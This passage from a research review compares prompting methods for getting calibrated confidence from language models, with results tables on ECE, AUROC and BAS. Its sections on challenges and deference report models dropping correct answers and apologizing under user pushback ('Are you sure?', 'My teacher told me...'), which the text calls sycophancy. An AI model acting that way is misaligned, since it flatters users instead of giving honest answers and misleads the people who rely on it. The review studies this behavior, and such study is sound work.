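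| Model | ECE, P(True) | ECE, percentage | ECE, phrase | Brier, P(True) | Brier, percentage | Brier, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.12 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.65 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.13 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.06 |
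| Qwen3 30B | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.68 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.13 | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.49 → 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 → 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.68 → 0.36 | 0.46 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.30 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Average | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.30 → 0.21 | 0.55 → 0.35 | 0.43 → 0.18 |

Attributing the answer to the user lowered ECE in all 18 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. Llama 3.1 70B's percentages and phrases barely changed. ECE also fell on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, by an average of 0.06 to 0.18 depending on the dataset and the way of measuring confidence. For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model tested, ECE on MMLU fell by 0.08 for P(True), 0.09 for percentages and 0.11 for phrases.

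Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that the model expresses more confidence in an answer it appears to have produced, since it would otherwise have given a different one. They recommend putting the model's answer in the user's message when asking for confidence, which requires no training or access to the model's internals.

Much of the improvement seems to come from a general drop in confidence. When the answer was attributed to the user, average confidence fell by 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases, while ECE fell by 0.179 and 0.261. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence value would have nearly the same effect on an overconfident model. The researchers do not report AUROC, and most of their plots showed no clear separation between right and wrong answers. The exception is one group of wrong answers, in which the models had almost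 no confidence when they were attributed to the user but up to 60% when they were attributed to the assistant.

One option in four is correct, so always stating 25% confidence would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Only one of the 18 Brier scores was better than that when the answer came from the model, and five were when it came from the user, none of them for percentages. So even with better calibration in this test, most of the models' stated percentages had worse Brier scores than a constant 25%.

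Two details limit what a user can expect from the method. First, the researchers compared the probabilities of all possible replies and corrected them for the model's general preference for some replies over others, rather than reading the number the model wrote. A user of a chat website can't do this. Second, the two prompts differ in more than attribution. One says "your answer" and makes the request in a second user message, while the other says "the answer" and makes the request in the first.

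### Supplying an answer without naming its author

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran a test that at first seems to contradict the ownership bias. They used the one-stage prompt of Tian and colleagues to test five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets. A program inserted an answer after "Guess:", and the model wrote only the probability. The prompt did not say where the answer came from. When the inserted answer was the model's own, the average confidence changed by at most 0.022 across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and about 97% of the individual values stayed the same.

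Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the assistant's message to the user's, while Kim and Kang always kept the answer in the assistant's message, so it looked like the model's own even though the prompt named no author. The model computes its next word from the text it is given, which is the same whether the model wrote the answer or a program inserted it. Reinserting the model's own answer in the same place should therefore change almost nothing. The 0.022 confirms that the insertion works as intended, but it doesn't measure the effect of moving the answer to the user's message.

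The same reasoning applies to the ownership bias. In the MMLU test, the model would have chosen at most one of the four options attributed to it. The models were more confident even in options they would not have chosen when these appeared in their own messages, so the bias depends on whether the model appears to have written the answer.

Kim and Kang's more important result comes from inserting other answers. They compared the model's confidence in the correct answer with its confidence in a plausible wrong one, which was another model's mistake on the same question. Confidence in the correct answer was only 0.056 higher on average. It was higher in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

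The same models averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on their own answers. That figure compares right and wrong answers to different questions, while the 55% compares two answers to the same question. The contrast suggests that stated confidence depends mostly on how hard the question looks and much less on which answer the model is rating. This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that stated confidence can be largely independent of the answer. It also limits what any second look can achieve, because the model would have to react to the answer itself to catch a particular mistake.

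The models gave low confidence to obviously unsuitable answers, averaging 0.18 when Kim and Kang inserted the correct answer to a different question. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's mistake. The model may have favored its own answer because it found that answer more convincing, without recognizing it as its own.

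Confidence also depended on how the answer was written. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the main form got 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative. The alternative form got slightly less confidence than a plausible wrong answer. A program that shortens or reformats an answer before the model looks at it again can therefore change its rating. Kim and Kang also advise against applying a confidence threshold set on a model's own answers to answers from elsewhere.

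### Three kinds of challenge

A follow-up challenge continues the original conversation and puts pressure on the answer. Challenges differ in how much they tell the model:

- Neutral doubt, such as "Are you sure?", does not claim that the answer is wrong and names no alternative.
- A contrary suggestion names another answer, with or without saying that the first one is wrong.
- A request to argue for another answer makes the model write the case against its own choice before it decides or states its confidence again.

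A message such as "I think that's wrong" falls between the first two, because it rejects the answer without offering another. On a yes-or-no question, however, rejecting one answer amounts to suggesting the other.

The experiments below test doubt and contrary suggestions, but none isolates the effect of asking the model to argue for another answer. When Yoon and colleagues removed every alternative from a model's reasoning, its confidence became much too high, so making the model write only the case against its answer would probably lower its confidence, in right answers as well as wrong ones. Tran also cites a study in which ChatGPT often failed to defend correct answers against invalid arguments. Asking for the best argument for each answer would at least not favour one side.

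### How often answers change

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of these challenges. It gave ten models from 2023 questions from seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged each answer, whether or not it was right, and asked for a final answer if the model's reply did not make its final choice clear. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

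| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| Disagreement from a user who claims a doctorate in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

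With every wording, the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but accuracy fell because they had started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4, for example, started with an accuracy of about 88% and changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that is about 92 right ones and 35 wrong ones. Even if all 35 had become right, accuracy would have fallen by 5.7 points, and the reported drop was 6.4.

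Some models changed their answers far more often than others. PaLM 2 Bison changed about 10% of its answers, while Claude 1.3 changed 62% and lost 35 points of accuracy. These models are three years old, so their rates are a poor guide to current models. Some changes had little to do with doubt about the question. On tasks with two possible labels, many models changed their answers mostly in one direction. For example, nearly all of Llama 2 7B's changes on a set of legal questions were from "yes" to "no".

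Tran tested the effects of an objection and a suggested answer separately, using short factual questions and models including Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. After the model's first answer, the user asked it to answer again, agreed with the answer, called it wrong without offering another, or suggested a right or wrong answer. Suggesting the right answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Suggesting a plausible wrong answer led the models to replace many right answers with wrong ones. In both cases, the models mostly followed the suggestion, and it made little difference whether the user also said the first answer was wrong.

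Telling the model that its answer was wrong, without offering another, led it to change correct answers but fixed almost no errors. Repeated requests up to the fifth turn fixed two of the 81 persistent errors mentioned above. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. When a question is open-ended, calling an answer wrong doesn't identify the right one, so a model that doesn't know the right answer can only keep its error or replace it with another.

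### How much a model should move

A contrary suggestion can be evidence, so some change in confidence is reasonable. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared the change in models' confidence with the change probability theory requires. The models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice said to come from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, which let them set both its answer and its accuracy.

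If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and r is the adviser's accuracy, the correct confidence after the adviser chooses the other answer is

p′ = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, this gives 0.63, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, r and 1 − r change places and confidence should rise to 0.90. Disagreement divides the odds by 7/3 and agreement multiplies them by the same factor, so the two kinds of advice are equally strong in terms of odds. A model should change its answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

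The models gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. They also kept an answer more often when they could see it. In the main experiment, on Gemma 3 12B, the model changed its first choice in 13.1% of cases when its answer was visible and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". With its answer visible, it never changed it after neutral or supporting advice. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, which is consistent with a bias toward its own answers. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

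Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from rescaled token probabilities, so their results don't show how a stated percentage would change. But they explain how one model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed, because its own earlier answer raises its confidence when nobody objects, and an objection then lowers that confidence more than the objection justifies.

### Confidence stated again after a challenge

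After challenging an answer, a user can ask the model to state its confidence again. The new confidence applies to the model's current answer, which may differ from its first, and the challenge may have influenced both that answer and the confidence.

Tran measured confidence in several ways over the same conversations. With Qwen2.5 7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only asked again and accuracy did not change. It also fell when the user had supplied the correct answer and accuracy rose. The probability of the answer's tokens often rose on the same turns. One more user message lowered the ECE of stated confidence and raised that of the token probabilities. A general decline in stated confidence would lower an overconfident model's ECE, so the lower ECE is not evidence that the model had reconsidered its answer. The decline in stated confidence was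 mostly limited to Qwen2.5 7B.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the prediction that newer models' stated confidence would rise over five turns as they built on their own earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence instead fell by 0.032, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. Claude's decline came mainly from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual and technical questions, all three models' confidence stayed close to 100%, which left little room to detect a change. The result for Claude is tentative because the statistical test for each model used only 15 observations.

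Confidence can also rise when an answer gets worse. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became more overconfident after critical follow-up messages. In a large share of the cases where its confidence increased, it had just replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study measured the model's internal confidence, not a stated number, but it shows why high confidence after a challenge doesn't guarantee that the answer was really checked and held up.

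### Using persistence as the confidence

Another approach is to check whether the model keeps its answer when challenged, instead of using the confidence number the model restates. If models abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones, an answer kept through several challenges is more likely to be right.

The figures from Laban and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a single challenge works. If we treat a changed answer as a withheld one, J is the share of wrong answers changed minus the share of right answers changed. For "Are you sure?", J is 0.116, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC is between 0.55 and 0.57 for the other four wordings, and ranges by model from 0.51 for PaLM 2 Bison to 0.62 for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 at 0.60. A single challenge therefore seems to separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, although these estimates use rates averaged over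 several tasks.

A changed answer is also a poor sign of an error when the model is usually right. In the GPT-4 example, 92 of the 127 answers that the model changed (72%) had been right, compared with about 91% of the answers it kept. Changed answers were therefore more likely to have been wrong, but a user who rejected all of them would have lost more right answers than wrong ones.

Letting the model abstain did somewhat better in one small test. Tran gave Qwen2.5 7B the option to abstain on answers it had kept when asked once to answer again. It abstained on 94% of the wrong answers but also on 62% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.66.

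Xiong and colleagues used several challenges per question. In their misleading-hint sampling, the program asks the question again with a hint such as "I think the answer should be", followed by a randomly generated wrong answer. The hint comes with the question, so the model does not have to defend an earlier reply. The confidence in the original answer ỹ is the share of M replies that agree with it:

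confidence = (number of replies equal to ỹ) / M.

With five replies, this can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The table compares this method with plain resampling, which repeats the question without hints and relies on the model's randomness to produce different replies. Both methods use GPT-3.5, five replies and step-by-step reasoning.

| Dataset | ECE, misleading hints | ECE, plain resampling | AUROC, misleading hints | AUROC, plain resampling |
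|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.886 | 0.927 |
| Professional law | 0.183 | 0.260 | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| Date calculations | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.673 | 0.668 |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 0.218 | 0.233 | 0.615 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.713 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.173 | 0.187 | 0.696 | 0.730 |

Both methods did better than asking once for a confidence after step-by-step reasoning, which had an average ECE of 0.250 and an AUROC of 0.564. The gain seems to come from asking several times, since the hints added no clear benefit over repetition. They improved average ECE by 0.014 but worsened average AUROC by 0.034. The pattern was the same when Xiong and colleagues weighted the replies by their stated confidence. ECE was then 0.142 with hints and 0.148 without, and AUROC was 0.702 with hints and 0.745 without.

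They also compared tentative hints ("I vaguely remember the answer is"), confident ones ("Undoubtedly the answer is") and ones that cite a source such as a textbook. The differences on StrategyQA were tiny, with an AUROC of 0.620 for tentative hints, 0.614 for confident hints and 0.608 for cited sources. The researchers suggest that a confident hint can make the model give up a right answer it held with moderate confidence.

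### Deference to the user

A changed answer is hard to interpret mainly because the model may simply be going along with the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy and link it partly to training on human judgements that reward agreement. Laban and colleagues found that models changed 25% of their right answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 54% when the user added "I don't think so", which contains no facts about the question. Models apologized in 70% of conversations when the user cited a teacher, compared with 23% for "Are you sure?".

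Changing an answer after an objection can be rational, because people who object are often right. The experimenter challenges right and wrong answers alike, but doesn't disclose this in the prompt. But the change doesn't measure the model's original uncertainty alone, because it also reflects the user's message, whether the model makes a polite concession or treats the objection as evidence.

A simple model shows how much this can weaken the signal. Suppose that a language model gives in on a share d of all questions, whatever it knows. On the remaining questions, it changes wrong answers with probability w and right answers with probability v. Then

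J = (1 − d)(w − v).

If w is 0.5 and v is 0.1, a model that never defers has a J of 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.70. If it defers on half of all questions, J falls to 0.2 and AUROC to 0.60. If it defers on every question (d = 1), it changes every answer, so persistence can't help the user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same is true of a model that never changes an answer, because w and v are then both 0.

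One result from Tran suggests that a model can repeat a user's answer without rating it as true. When a user's plausible wrong answer persuaded Qwen2.5 7B to abandon a right one, the probability it assigned to its answer being true, P(True), fell by 0.85 on average from the first answer to the new one. In such cases, asking the model separately whether its new answer is true would expose the error. Tran measured this on one small model and one dataset, and P(True) requires access to token probabilities.

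This may also explain why the ownership bias seems to be the opposite of sycophancy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model should give more confidence to the user's answers, whereas theirs gave less. But their prompt presents the answer as part of an exercise, and the user does not claim to believe it or object to anything the model has said. The model also only has to rate the answer, not choose between it and its own. A model could well give in to a user in conversation and still judge the same answer more critically when asked for a rating.

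The models tested by Kumaran and colleagues also overreacted to an adviser that the prompt described as another language model, so attributing a challenge to a third party instead of the user may not remove the problem of deference. Plain resampling avoids it because it adds no challenge or suggestion to the prompt, and on GPT-3.5 it separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as misleading hints did.

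## Whether any strategy is best across models

No prompt is consistently best in the published comparisons. Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and no prompt did best on every dataset with either model. The best prompt also varies across later comparisons, although asking for several guesses does well in most of them.

### The conflict between two early studies

In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that chat models can state well-calibrated confidence, while Xiong and colleagues reported severe overconfidence. The two studies apply different standards. Tian and colleagues compare stated confidence with the models' own probabilities, which were usually less well calibrated. Xiong and colleagues count any ECE above 0.25 as a significant deviation from ideal performance. With the single-guess prompt of Tian and colleagues, ECE exceeds 0.25 in 6 of 15 combinations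 of model and dataset, including all five on TruthfulQA. With the plain prompt of Xiong and colleagues, it does so in 31 of 40.

Three models appear in both studies. The table shows the average ECE over each study's datasets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Model | Tian and colleagues, one guess | Xiong and colleagues, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.23 (0.07–0.39) | 0.38 (0.22–0.66) |
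| GPT-4 | 0.19 (0.02–0.35) | 0.18 (0.09–0.31) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.22 (0.07–0.39) | 0.44 (0.26–0.72) |

The two studies found almost the same average error for GPT-4 and differ mainly in how they describe it. The second study found much larger errors for the other two models. Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and Vicuna 13B, whose average ECEs of 0.52 and 0.46 add to the impression of severe overconfidence.

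When Yang and colleagues ran both prompts on the same models and questions, the prompt from Tian and colleagues gave better calibrated confidence, particularly with large models. The difference in prompts therefore explains part of the conflict, but not all of it. If only the prompt differed, GPT-4's results should differ clearly between the two studies, but they don't.

The choice of questions explains much of the remaining difference between the results. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall, whereas Xiong and colleagues included arithmetic and told the model not to explain its answer. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 on GSM8K when it answered without working the problems out, compared with 0.10 when it could reason first. Yang and colleagues used no arithmetic dataset, so their test doesn't cover the tasks on which Xiong and colleagues found the largest errors.

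### Rankings that change with the task

Comparing a top-k prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt shows how much the task can change the ranking. Xiong and colleagues tested both prompts on GPT-3.5 and, in an appendix, on GPT-3. Each table cell gives the chain-of-thought result first and the top-k result second.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | ECE, GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, GPT-3 | ECE, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
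| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80% / 23% | 0.101 / 0.196 | 52% / 12% | 0.475 / 0.774 |
| Date calculations | 73% / 33% | 0.234 / 0.261 | 62% / 16% | 0.374 / 0.835 |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 68% / 61% | 0.220 / 0.140 | 68% / 60% | 0.297 / 0.390 |
| Professional law | 52% / 42% | 0.397 / 0.167 | 45% / 45% | 0.534 / 0.416 |
| Business ethics | 61% / 67% | 0.300 / 0.124 | 59% / 61% | 0.409 / 0.182 |

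On GPT-3.5, the chain-of-thought prompt had a lower ECE than the top-k prompt on the two calculation tasks but a higher one on the other three. On law and ethics, its ECE was more than twice the top-k prompt's.

Accuracy explains almost all of the chain-of-thought results. If GPT-3.5 had given the same answers but stated 90% every time, its ECE would have been 0.10 on mathematics, 0.17 on dates, 0.22 on StrategyQA, 0.38 on law and 0.29 on ethics. Four of these five values are within 0.02 of the measured ones.

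Confidence under the top-k prompt varied more with the task. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 42% on mathematics, 59% on both dates and law, 75% on StrategyQA and 79% on ethics. These limits are in roughly the same order as the model's accuracy on the five datasets. The top-k prompt also had the higher AUROC on all five, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.56.

Which prompt is better therefore also depends on what the user needs. On GSM8K, the top-k prompt ranks the answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.585 compared with 0.548, but more than three quarters of those answers are wrong. Letting the model reason is better for users who want the problems solved. On business ethics, the top-k prompt is better on all three measures.

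### Rankings that change with the model

The result for GPT-3 is the opposite of the overall one. Averaged over the five datasets, GPT-3 had a lower ECE with a chain of thought (0.42) than with the top-k prompt (0.52), whereas GPT-3.5 had a lower ECE with the top-k prompt (0.18) than with a chain of thought (0.25). The two models also did better with different prompts on StrategyQA alone.

The likely reason is that listing several guesses did little to lower GPT-3's confidence. If GPT-3 was overconfident at every level, its average confidence on GSM8K was about 89% under the top-k prompt, more than twice the maximum possible for GPT-3.5. A top-k prompt improves calibration only if the model assigns some probability to its other guesses.

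Xiong and colleagues ranked all five of their prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The top-k prompt ranked first on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, self-probing, which shows the model its answer in a new conversation, gave the most consistent improvement over the plain prompt. The gains were smaller on GPT-4, but it also had less room to improve, since its average ECE with the plain prompt on these five datasets was 0.18, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5.

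Two models and five datasets provide only weak evidence for ranking the strategies. Still, in these results the best prompt for GPT-3.5 was not the best for its successor, even though the same company made both.

### Small and large models

Yang and colleagues found that worked examples, a ranking of four guesses and combinations of several techniques made stated confidence clearly less reliable in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the large models, the same additions helped more than simple changes of wording did.

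The best prompt for the large models combined the words "best guess", a request for a probability, the description of the sources of uncertainty, and the five worked examples.

With this combined prompt, the large models' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues averaged over all prompts, the models with at least 70 billion parameters had an ECE of around 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The two figures cover slightly different groups of models, but the best prompt appears to have improved on a typical one by only a few points.

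Yang and colleagues tested most of the elements separately but did not remove them one at a time from the combined prompt, so it is unclear whether all four are necessary.

Newer small models don't clearly follow this pattern, so model size alone is a poor guide to which prompt will work. In 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B was generally better calibrated when asked for several guesses than for one, except in competition mathematics. The reversal may apply only to the small models of early 2024, or to long prompts with examples that such models tend to copy.

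### How much the prompt matters

Published tables can be used to compare the effect of the prompt on ECE with the effects of the model and the questions. The spread between prompts is the highest average ECE minus the lowest, where each prompt's ECE is averaged over all models and datasets. The same calculation gives the spread between models and between datasets.

The most balanced data come from Tian and colleagues, who ran four one-stage prompts that need no labelled questions on all five models and all three datasets. Depending on the prompt, the model had to give one, two or four guesses, or a phrase such as "likely". The plain-prompt results of Xiong and colleagues allow a similar calculation for models and datasets, but their figures for other prompts cover fewer models. The newest data, from Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) in *BAS*, cover a single prompt on twelve models and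 three datasets: SimpleQA, the medical exam MedQA, and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Study | Spread between prompts | Spread between models | Spread between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 0.09 (4 prompts) | 0.08 (5 models) | 0.28 (3 datasets) |
| Xiong and colleagues | 0.24 (4 prompts, GPT-3.5 only) | 0.34 (5 models) | 0.38 (8 datasets) |
| Wu and colleagues | – | 0.38 (12 models) | 0.60 (3 datasets) |

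In the data from Tian and colleagues, changing the prompt mattered about as much as changing the model. Average ECE ranged from 0.13 with four guesses to 0.22 with one, and from 0.15 for GPT-4 to 0.23 for Claude 1. The choice of questions mattered about three times as much, with an average ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on TruthfulQA. In the data from Xiong and colleagues, the prompt mattered less than either the model or the dataset, and part of the prompt's effect comes from the jump in accuracy when GPT-3.5 reasons first. A spread also tends to grow with the number of items compared, which inflates the spread for the twelve models in the last row relative to the five in the other rows.

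In the newest results, each of the twelve models had an ECE at least 0.45 higher on its worst dataset than on its best. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.035 on MedQA, where it answered 91% of the questions correctly, and 0.738 on AIME, where it solved 7 of the 60 problems. A model that states high confidence on every question will show this pattern. A calibration figure is therefore of little use for judging a model or a prompt unless the dataset and accuracy are reported with it.

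Some changes to a prompt have almost no effect. Xiong and colleagues put "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" in front of a chain-of-thought prompt for GPT-3.5. ECE was 0.274 with the confident version and 0.281 with the cautious one, so the cautious instruction did not reduce overconfidence. AUROC also differed little, at 0.568 with the confident version and 0.595 with the cautious one.

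### Prompt styles and token probabilities

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, conclude that prompts with a few worked examples are the most effective of the four styles they compared. The other three were a request for an answer with a probability, a plain question, and a chain of thought. They tested twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions.

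That conclusion concerns token probabilities and small auxiliary models that the researchers trained to predict whether an answer is right. The study can't compare stated confidence across styles, because only the first of the four prompts asks the model for a probability.

The token probabilities show a familiar problem. The table gives results for the five largest models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Results with a plain question come first, followed by those with worked examples.

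| Model | ECE of token probabilities | Selective-accuracy AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.447 → 0.235 | 0.713 → 0.584 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.458 → 0.336 | 0.747 → 0.532 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.308 → 0.172 | 0.722 → 0.640 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.483 → 0.220 | 0.734 → 0.645 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.412 → 0.369 | 0.637 → 0.574 |

Examples lowered ECE for all five models, but they also lowered selective-accuracy AUC for all five. Selective-accuracy AUC normally rises with accuracy, and Xia and colleagues report that examples improved accuracy overall. The stated probabilities therefore probably became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which ECE does not measure, even though their overall level improved.

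Stated confidence performed poorly with the one prompt used to elicit it. On Natural Questions, the five models had ECEs between 0.41 and 0.51 and Brier scores between 0.38 and 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The prompt was based on the work of Tian and colleagues, so their style of prompt does not guarantee good calibration on other models and questions.

### Comparisons on newer models

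Wu and colleagues also compared four prompting strategies on five models, two of which, gpt-oss-120b and Grok-3 Mini, came out in 2025. The first was a one-stage prompt. The second, which they call self-reflection, asked for the confidence in a separate step after the answer. The third was a top-k prompt with three guesses, and the fourth combined the top-k prompt with self-reflection.

Their main measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), rates how useful the stated confidence is for deciding whether to show an answer. Suppose a system shows an answer only if the stated confidence s is at least t. A right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A cautious user with a threshold of 0.9 therefore loses 9 points for each wrong answer, while a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

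score = s for a right answer, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

The best possible average is 1. A wrong answer scores −0.50 at a confidence of 0.7, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. On the ten invented answers from the beginning, prompt A scores −0.02, prompt B 0.23 and prompt C 0.46, the same order as under the Brier score.

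The table shows the average BAS on SimpleQA.

| Model | One-stage | Self-reflection | Top-k | Top-k with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

The top-k prompt ranked first on all five models, the most consistent ranking in any of these comparisons, and it needs only one request. Adding self-reflection to it made the result worse every time, so combining two techniques that each help doesn't necessarily improve the result.

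The prompt also changed the ranking of the models. With the one-stage prompt, Grok-3 Mini ranked second and GPT-4o mini last. With the top-k prompt, Grok-3 Mini fell to fourth, behind GPT-4o mini. A leaderboard that uses only one confidence prompt therefore partly measures how well each model responds to that prompt.

SimpleQA is close to an ideal case for a top-k prompt. With the one-stage prompt, the five models answered only 9% to 20% of the questions correctly, so almost any reduction in confidence helps, and BAS rewards it strongly because its penalty is steepest near 100%. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy and the ranking of the answers hardly changed between the four methods, so the gain came from lower stated confidence. The test doesn't measure how the top-k prompt would do on questions the models mostly get right. On TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, going from two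 guesses to four made all five of the 2023 chat models slightly worse calibrated.

Every score in the table is also below 0, the score a system would get by withholding every answer. Lowering the models' confidence with a top-k prompt made them less harmful to rely on, but still not useful by this measure.

### Prompting compared with recalibration

If the top-k prompt mainly lowers the stated confidences, a correction fitted on labelled questions should do at least as well. Wu and colleagues tried such a correction on SimpleQA, applying isotonic regression to the confidences from the one-stage prompt. Isotonic regression replaces each stated confidence with a value fitted to the observed accuracy and never reverses the order of two answers.

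| Model | BAS, one-stage | BAS, top-k | BAS, one-stage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.50 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 |

The correction beat the top-k prompt on every model and reduced ECE from 0.61–0.89 to 0.02–0.06. For gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small set of labelled questions gave most of the benefit. The correction depends on those questions resembling the ones the system will be asked, whereas a top-k prompt needs no labelled questions.

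The corrected scores are still very low, about what each model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that is right on a share a of the questions and always states a has a BAS of a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). This is 0.020 for Llama 3.3 70B, which got 19.4% right, and between 0.004 and 0.021 for the other four models. Llama 3.3 70B could have scored up to 0.194 if its confidences had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Neither the prompt nor the correction came close to that, because the one-stage confidences contained little information about which answers were right.

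### Is there a winner for ranking answers?

Since a correction can fix the overall level of confidence, how prompts compare on discrimination matters more, but recent evidence on this is thinner. Mei and colleagues found that their four prompts made little difference on reasoning models, but they measured calibration, not AUROC. The models still differed from one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest ECE overall, while DeepSeek R1 did better on StrategyQA and GPQA.

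Wu and colleagues found a clear advantage for the top-k prompt on SimpleQA, which Mei and colleagues also used. The type of model may explain why the two studies' results differ. The top-k prompt improved scores by only 0.44 on gpt-oss-120b and 0.36 on Grok-3 Mini, which reason before they answer, compared with 2.7 to 3.4 on the other three models.

The best candidate for improving the ranking is the distribution prompt of Wang and colleagues, which divides a total probability of 1 among all the candidate answers. It had the highest average AUROC on all five of their models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. But Wang and colleagues were testing their own prompt, they compared it with only a few others, and it worsened calibration on easy medical questions and in competition mathematics. Asking for confidence after the answer is the other choice with fairly broad support, since it improved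 AUROC in 20 of Kale's 21 comparisons on seven models. The two can be combined, because a model can reason its way to an answer and then distribute the probability.

A stronger test would give every prompt the same answers to rate. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs (2026)* uses medical consultation prompts that make this possible. One shows the model a proposed answer and asks only for a score from 0 to 100, while another asks for an explanation before the score. A top-k prompt doesn't fit this design as easily because it asks the model to generate its own answers.

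## How to choose and test a prompt for a given model

Published rankings of prompts change with the model and the task, so they are useful for finding candidates but not enough to choose one. Choosing among them requires testing them on the model that will be used, with questions like those it will receive.

### The procedure

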